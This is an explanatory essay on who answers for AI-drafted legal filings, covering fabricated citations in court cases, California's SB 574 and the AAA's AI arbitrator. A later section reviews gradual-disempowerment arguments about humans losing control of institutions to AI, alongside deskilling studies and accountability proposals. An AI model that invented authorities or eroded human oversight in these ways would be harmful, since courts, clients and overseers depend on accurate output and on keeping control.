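California's SB 947 penalises the employer if nobody properly checks an automated dismissal. American courts put more of the responsibility for legal documents on an individual. A lawyer must sign any brief she files and answer for its contents, whether she, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote it. If personal accountability keeps people using their own judgment, the effect should be visible in lawyers' filings.

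### What a signature promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or similar paper, as Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* sets out. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The signer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, her legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. If she hasn't made that inquiry, the judge can fine her and normally holds her firm jointly responsible. The penalty cannot be heavier than needed to deter a repeat.

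Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent, diligent and honest with the court. A lawyer who breaks them can lose her licence, a much bigger threat than most fines. Even so, *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

These duties apply whether or not the lawyer used AI. On 4 December 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief and couldn't explain where the cases had come from. Without trying to find out, the court removed the arguments that relied on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because she should have checked the cases wherever they came from. Under SB 947, by contrast,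 someone may have to work out whether an employer relied "primarily" on software before the main duties apply.

### From a $5,000 fine to a lost case

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a man was suing an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. At least six of the decisions it cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two men stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them both for the original mistake and for standing by the fakes.

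Some later penalties have been much harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In Ontario, a disciplinary tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs, as Law Times reported in *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). An expert told the publication that nobody else in Canada had yet received a higher costs order of this kind.

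In the American case with perhaps the most serious penalty, a federal judge in New York ended the suit because of a lawyer's false citations, so the client lost despite having filed nothing. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the citations.

Other judges have been far more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases.

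The High Court in England gave its main warning in June 2025, when it considered *Ayinde v Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who file fake material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators rather than start contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that they had to make sure their lawyers followed guidance, not just issue it.

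*England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

### What the counts can show

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely cited list of such cases. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds are American, based on October figures in Vaquill AI (2026).

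Charlotin's list includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI had made up. He leaves out allegations, except for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list can't include fakes that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

Many of the people who submit AI-tainted court filings aren't lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and 160 involving people who represented themselves. Of the 100 confirmed and suspected British incidents in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 per cent were classed as self-represented and 18 per cent involved lawyers. People without a lawyer also sign their own filings, but they have no licence to lose and may be unable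 to tell a real precedent from a fake one.

A running total can only go up, so its growth doesn't show that filings are getting worse. A rise in new cases wouldn't show that either. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs one year, 10 contain fakes and courts catch 2. The next year they file 4,000, 20 contain fakes and courts catch 10. The number caught has risen fivefold, while the share of briefs with fakes has halved from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

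*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares the American entries with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and estimates a rate of one documented incident per 41,000 cases. But Clio accepts that many fakes go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many of those 40 million cases involved an AI-written document.

The number of new cases has started to fall. After steep growth through 2025, Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert wrote. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, better AI has reduced these errors more than the threat of punishment has.

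Some of the errors may also have become harder to see. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). A search of a legal database quickly shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

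### Does liability make lawyers check?

A lawyer thinking only of her own finances would check an AI-written brief if

*k* < *p* × *q* × *S*

where *k* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the brief contains a false citation, *q* is the chance that someone catches it and *S* is what being caught costs her.

Suppose a lawyer's brief cites 20 cases, and reading the relevant part of each takes five minutes. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $500. If 2 per cent of such briefs contain a false citation and courts or opponents catch half of those, checking saves her money only if being caught would cost her more than $50,000. A $5,000 fine would give her almost no reason to check, but the risk of losing her licence or clients might be enough.

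As in the earlier reviewer-cost model, better software weakens the incentive to check. If only 0.2 per cent of briefs contained a false citation, being caught would have to cost the lawyer $500,000 for a full check to be worthwhile. She could instead spend a minute per case confirming only that it exists, for $100 in total, but she would miss false quotations.

Lawyers who charge by the hour may be able to bill the client for checking, but those who work for a share of the winnings, as many lawyers for injured people do, bear the cost themselves. This may help explain why the plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56 per cent of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample. Half of the firms in the sample were lawyers practising alone, and another 40 per cent had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices often have nobody else to check a brief, but they also handle a lot of litigation, so these figures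 don't prove they are more careless. Many of the lawyers also hadn't understood that AI tools invent things, and a penalty can't make people guard against a risk they don't know about.

The client may lose more than the lawyer does. American rules generally protect clients from fines for their lawyers' bad legal arguments, but not from losing the motion or the whole case. A client can rarely check the brief before it is filed. She could sue for malpractice afterward, but she would normally have to show that she would have won with a competent lawyer.

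However, courts have an unusually good way of catching errors. The opposing lawyer gets a copy of every brief, knows how to check it and gains if it is wrong. The New York order for $39,000 even paid the people who did the checking. Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice the other side's fakes, according to an ABA Journal report that Currier (2026) reposted. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for her care has no comparable party checking the refusal for her.

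The threat of sanctions gives lawyers a reason to verify citations, but that is only a small part of legal judgment. A lawyer also decides whether to sue, which arguments to make and what to concede. She could let a language model make all of those decisions and check only that every cited case is real and accurately described. She could then sign the brief without fear of a sanction, even if weak arguments lost her client the case.

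Some lawyers don't reconsider their work even after someone finds errors in it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court fined him $2,500 but did not fine the firm.

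### Is the signer a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how a person can be blamed for a failure despite having little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's account the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where operators had to take over from complex systems that gave them confusing information. The captain of the USS John McCain was in a similar position because his helmsmen's controls didn't clearly show who was steering.

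Most lawyers who cite fake cases had far more control than that. They chose the tool, could look up every citation and could delete anything they doubted. Even under a tight deadline, a lawyer can usually ask for more time or cite fewer cases. It is fair to blame a lawyer for not checking if she could easily have done so.

Elish's idea fits better where the signer didn't choose the tool. A junior lawyer may have to use software her firm bought and meet a quota she can't meet if she checks its output. A local lawyer may also receive an out-of-state firm's brief just before the deadline, as happened in a Delaware case. The local lawyer there took responsibility for the errors anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. So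 courts can take a signer's limited control into account, although the judge in *Mata* fined the colleague who signed as well as the lawyer who used ChatGPT.

Vendors also avoid most of the blame. Rule 11 lets judges sanction lawyers, firms and parties, but not the company whose product made up the case. ChatGPT accounted for 18 of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, but others involved specialist products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal research companies. She cites research by her Stanford colleagues that found frequent hallucinations in legal tools whose sellers claimed to avoid or eliminate them. A lawyer who trusted such a claim should still have checked, but the seller contributed to the mistake. Holding vendors liable, as Derek Mobley is trying to do with Workday, would give them a stronger reason to prevent such mistakes.

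### California limits what lawyers can delegate

On 30 September 2026, the day he signed SB 947, Governor Newsom also signed Senate Bill 574. His office said it bars lawyers from handing core legal work "such as drafting briefs" to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), doesn't mention drafting briefs. It forbids a lawyer to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, without defining that phrase, but lets her use AI to assist her if she:

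- keeps confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access
- takes reasonable steps to verify the output and correct mistakes
- tells the court when she has used generative AI for a document she submits

A lawyer can therefore probably have AI write a first draft, as long as she checks it and discloses that she used AI. It is less clear whether she has delegated the practice of law if the AI also chose the arguments and she changed nothing. If courts decided that she had, the ban on delegation would protect judgment in a way that citation checks can't, but courts would need some way to find out what she had contributed.

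The law also bans any citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing hasn't "personally verified". An earlier version said "read and verified" (Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*). Dropping "read" arguably allows the one-minute check, at least when the brief doesn't quote the case.

A lawyer can avoid sanctions under this section by withdrawing or correcting the document within 21 days of a challenge, so the penalties are weaker than they look. In the formula above, *S* then falls to the cost of the correction and some embarrassment, though California's State Bar can still discipline the lawyer. The federal rule allows the same 21 days when an opponent asks for sanctions, but not when judges act on their own initiative.

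Judges got lighter treatment. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *SB 574* (2026) would have required judges to disclose whether they had relied on AI for a ruling. The final law only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard, under which judges should consider disclosing AI use in content they provide to the public. Los Angeles County's court is testing an AI clerk to help judges.

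### Arbitrators who start from an AI draft

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions.

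The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes an arbitration process that uses AI only if both sides agree. Either side can insist on an ordinary arbitrator. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

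The parties can therefore correct a misunderstanding before anyone decides the case, a chance the delivery driver dismissed under SB 947 may never get. They also save money, 35 to 45 per cent according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. In a dispute over a small unpaid bill, the realistic alternative may be to give up the claim.

An AAA official told Akin Gump (*International Arbitration*) that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award. But an arbitrator takes much less personal risk by signing than a lawyer does. American law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over their decisions, and courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator also reads a finished draft before writing anything, although reviewers probably find mistakes more easily if they form their own view first.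 The main safeguards are the arbitrator's professional conscience and the AAA's interest in keeping its customers' trust.

SB 574 may prevent the service from operating in California. It says an arbitrator may not delegate "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI, and applying the law to the evidence is surely part of that process. The AAA opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* concluded that an earlier version would rule out the AI arbitrator in California cases. The AAA could argue that an arbitrator who is free to reject the AI's draft has not delegated any part of the decision.

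The removal test from the first section would help a court decide whether arbitrators had delegated their decision to AI, and would help parties decide whether to consent. If arbitrators almost never changed the AI's drafts substantially, a court would have good reason to call it delegation, though two builders who wanted a quick and cheap answer might be happy with it.

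## Whether institutions can keep the choice as AI improves

Two builders who are offered the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator can insist on a human one. They have that choice because enough human arbitrators still make a living. If nearly everyone picked the cheaper AI service, human arbitrators could become rare and expensive without anyone deciding to abolish them. Banks and hospitals could lose their choice in a similar way if their competitors made human judgment unaffordable.

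### Gradual disempowerment in four premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about society as a whole. They don't assume that AI systems rebel. One of the authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours that people could lose control of their future even if AI faithfully did what its operators wanted. The argument has four premises:

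1. Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, consent and judgment.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Companies and states that replace people gain on those that don't.
4. The laws that might stop this come from institutions that are changing in the same way.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, defends the first premise by pointing out that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders can't have an economy or an army without citizens. An institution's need for people can also limit the harm it does. When Australia's benefits agency relied on officers to investigate data matches, it could pursue only about 20,000 people a year.

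Oil states suggest what happens when governments stop depending on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a government funded by oil has little reason to look after its citizens, and that the same would be true of one funded by taxes on AI. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens, who still can't vote their rulers out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass taxes on AI while governments still depend on their citizens.

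The third premise doesn't require a rival to remove everybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even if a person still holds every job.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes where the fourth premise could lead. Each time an institution bypasses its staff to save time, it gets worse at exercising judgment. Eventually people could keep their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to dispute what the systems decide, so the electorate's review would be nominal.

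Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, limiting its autonomy in some areas, and taxing the revenue it generates. They accept that companies might evade these measures and that the measures may not work well unless many countries adopt them.

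### How hard competition pushes

The third premise depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose banks that have dropped their reviewers make 10 per cent of all loans, and banks that keep them make the other 90. If lending grows each year by a factor of *g*ₐ in the first group and *g*ₕ in the second, the first group catches up after

*t* = ln 9 ÷ ln(*g*ₐ/*g*ₕ)

years. If the first group grows by 12 per cent a year and the second by 7, that takes 48 years. If they grow by 30 and 5 per cent, it takes about 10. No bank changes its policy in either case. Fewer borrowers get a human assessment because more of them go to the cheaper lenders.

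A legislature could easily pass a law within forty-eight years but might not manage it in ten. The law could also change the growth rates, for example by making banks pay more for their mistakes, as long as reviewers still prevent some of those mistakes.

Welfare agencies and courts don't compete for customers, so the pressure on them to replace human judgment comes mainly from budgets. The Australian agency had no competitor when it took its officers out of Robodebt, so substitution can happen without competition. But budget pressure is easier to resist than competition, because a parliament can vote an agency more money, while a bank can do little about a cheaper rival.

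### Is there time to respond?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the main case that AI will spread slowly, and so that the second premise won't come true soon. If the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind what AI can do, institutions will still need people for a long time.

AI's abilities have grown quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2.

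Workplaces seem to be changing less dramatically. EconoTimes summarises an April 2026 report by an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies. Workers were spending more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but the researchers found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required. So Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about adoption. But once an agent can do a job, an organisation that wants to replace people can do so without waiting for the technology to improve.

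Success on freelance projects also doesn't give AI agents the authority to decide. A freelancer's client writes the brief, judges the result and can reject it. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing care didn't write the rules that the software applies, and she can't quickly switch insurers. A higher score on the index means that agents are better at doing what clients ask, but someone must still be entitled to instruct them on behalf of the people affected.

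*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) tests this distinction by imagining an AI that performs every specified task flawlessly. Even then, someone has to decide which purposes should govern, whose interests count and who answers for the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if AI is to serve human purposes, people must authorise and revise its goals, even when machines do the routine checking. Both papers argue that people ought to decide, but they can't show that people will keep doing so, since an institution could hand over the choice of goals as casually as it handed over drafting letters.

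### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the fourth premise. He argues that scenarios like Kulveit's include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat society as passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and creative workers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

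The machine-breakers lost, though, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, so it gets weaker if the second premise is true. Voting doesn't depend on employers needing workers, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to elect representatives who ban AI from critical sectors or license it.

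Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of the argument but denies that it ends with everyone losing power. If wages vanished, the income would go to owners of capital, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of a few countries and companies would keep formal control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. Davidson guesses that, if researchers work out how to make AI do what people intend, a few people holding extreme power is about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered.

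Davidson also thinks those few leaders could coordinate. They would face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement once but loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year if both respect a limit on AI, and 8 if neither does. A company that breaks the limit alone earns 14 that year, after which the agreement is over. Keeping to it pays if

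*δ* ≥ (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 8) ≈ 0.67

where *δ* is how much the company values next year's profit compared with this year's. Most companies are that patient. But if breaking the limit alone earned 40, the threshold would be 0.94, and a company that expected to be far ahead within a year might not care about the years after. The agreement also fails if neither side can tell when the other is cheating.

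Formal power may not be enough to keep control of decisions. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in tax rates. English kings did notice when they were losing power, though, and they fought to keep it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. People who run governments and AI companies today would probably resist too, if they could see that they were losing power.

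Even if Davidson is right, a benefit claimant gains little from a few dozen executives and officials remaining in charge. He agrees that states may lose their incentive to serve people whose work they no longer need. That loss alone would make a welfare agency or a public insurer less accountable.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposes giving everyone an AI representative that is loyal to its user and as capable as those of companies and governments. People could then foresee the danger and use their votes and savings to prevent it, which would make the fourth premise false. Commenters on the essay doubted that the representatives would be equal, because a government could run thousands of better models against one citizen's representative. It could also require every representative to put the law first,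 and then rewrite the law. One commenter asked what a representative could do for someone with nothing left to bargain with. It could still help that person vote, but it couldn't create demand for their labor.

### Skills that fade when software helps

People who want to keep the choice also need to keep the ability to exercise it. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland (Budzyń et al., *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) suggests that even experts can lose some of that ability quickly. Four centres had begun using software that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The main comparison included only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

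| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

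The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Such software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, so the later patients may have had fewer of them. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill doctors lost by using the software.

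People who learn a skill with AI may never acquire it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), Turkish high-school students practised maths with GPT-4. Those using an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students who had no AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which people must do when they review code written by AI.

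Yao worries about people losing the ability to explain, challenge or repair work they have delegated, a loss he calls capacity dissolution. It is hard to notice because people still get reports and decisions, which may even look better than before. Not every lost skill matters, though. Yao notes that most people can no longer calculate with logarithm tables, and they get by.

Reviewers who lose skill are also harder to justify financially. In the earlier reviewer-cost model, a reviewer who prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases paid for herself if 15 per cent of wronged people obtained a remedy. If her skill fell by a fifth, she would prevent 32 errors, and about 19 per cent would have to obtain a remedy for her to pay for herself. A deployer might then give her fewer cases or less time, so she would get less practice and catch still fewer errors. Her override rate would fall too, which could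 look like proof that the software had improved.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, a late 2025 essay, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI systems are likely to destroy civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, because they erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. Such institutions adapt because the people in them disagree, take intellectual risks and answer to each other. A junior official who gets a finished answer from a chatbot, for example, has less reason to ask the colleague who would have told her she was wrong.

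A critic could answer that institutions can do all this to themselves without AI. Robodebt removed experienced officers and replaced investigation with income averaging. It also isolated recipients by sending them letters that left out the compliance team's phone number. If income averaging can have these effects, they aren't specific to AI. AI doesn't always have them, either. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists kept reading every scan and found more cancers. Yao adds that AI can make people better able to take part in public life, for example by translating for them or supporting disabled users.

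Jedlička's complaint about technological determinism also applies to this essay, although he directs it at other authors. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that they are describing what AI makes easy. A tool that supplies finished answers makes it easy to skip the argument, and a busy office will often do so. The experiments on learning support that much, but the hint-giving tutor also shows that a designer can reduce the harm. Neither Hartzog and Silbey nor anyone else yet has nearly enough evidence to justify the word "destroys".

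### Accountability without a better reviewer

If AI became so good that human changes nearly always made individual decisions worse, requiring a reviewer would mean accepting more errors or settling for review in name only. The business scholar Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that human reviewers already come too late, because the important choices are what a system optimises and which data it uses, and an official at the end of the process sees only the results. He wants legislators and agencies to set limits before deployment and to require vendors to show how their systems meet those limits before winning a contract.

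Limits set in advance still need something to enforce them. Four arrangements could do so without a person who outperforms the machine.

The first is strict liability, which makes a deployer pay for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, each of whom loses $5,000, and no reviewer could do better. Under a negligence rule, the bank may owe nothing, because a careful bank would have used the same model. Under strict liability it owes $5 million a year, so software that made half as many mistakes would be worth up to $2.5 million a year to the bank.

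A Canadian tribunal has already rejected a company's attempt to blame its software. In the case, which Li and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found that the airline had been careless, a finding that strict liability would not require. For AI agents that act with little supervision, *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp". Voters could limit how large an A-corp may grow until it has a record of being trustworthy.

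Somebody still has to establish which refusals were wrong. Sometimes an applicant can prove a factual error, as when the courier shows that the default belonged to another woman with her name. A regulator could also require the bank to lend to 500 randomly chosen applicants it had refused. If only 10 per cent defaulted, and the bank breaks even at 14 per cent, the model has been too strict with refused applicants as a group. Neither method can determine whether a hospital stay should excuse missed payments. That decision requires authority rather than better predictions, so a court or ombudsman would have to make it.

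Strict liability also doesn't protect human judgment in individual cases. If reviewers add errors, strict liability gives the bank another reason to remove them. The bank would still be accountable, and the courier would still have a remedy, after the officer was gone.

Insurance could make deployers feel that liability sooner. A deployer with a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $50 million may ignore the risk, but it will notice an annual premium of $500,000 or more. The insurer, which sees claims from many deployers, can charge less to those that test their systems. However, premiums reflect only the harm people claim for. If one wronged person in ten claims, the premium covers a tenth of the damage. Insurers also rely on losses being fairly independent, as house fires in different cities are, but if hundreds of banks use the same faulty model, the claims will arrive together.

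An independent AI advocate for each affected person could help people make more of those claims. The advocate would have a much smaller task than Greenblatt's representatives, since it would only have to read a case file and submit an appeal. If advocates appealed 90 per cent of wrongful refusals in Medicare Advantage and won as often as the people who appealed in 2024, the chance of reversing a wrongful refusal would rise from 9.3 to 73 per cent. The penalty needed to make wrongful refusals unprofitable would fall from 9.8 times what each one saves the insurer to about 0.4 times that amount.

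The insurer should not choose or pay for the advocate. Ideally, the two would also use different models, although the study Hill cites suggests that even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Greenblatt's proposal to require AI companies to let outsiders adapt their models would help, because a patients' group could then train an advocate without building a model from scratch. An independent body would still have to decide the appeals, and it would need enough staff or software to handle millions more of them.

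The last arrangement is a public power to withdraw a system. An aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft although none of its staff fly it better than the airline's pilots. Similarly, a legislature can stop an agency from using software to decide benefit claims without being able to decide them better itself. Santoro suggests that some systems should pause automatically when their results leave an expected range, so that pausing them doesn't depend on political courage.

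Pausing a system is a real option only if something else can do its work. Suppose an agency's software decides a million claims a year, and its remaining officers could decide 20,000. A one-month pause would leave them with about 83,000 claims, more than four years' work. Ministers and the vendor would both know this. Yao argues more generally that refusing a system preserves people's agency only if they can do something after refusing.

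The agency could keep its officers in practice by having them decide a random 5 per cent of claims without AI. It would need enough officers to decide 50,000 claims a year, and they could train others in an emergency. But if the officers' error rate were 2 percentage points higher than the software's, 1,000 more people a year would get wrong decisions so that everyone else could have a fallback. The agency could reduce that number by running the software on those claims afterwards and reopening any where its result differed from the officer's decision.
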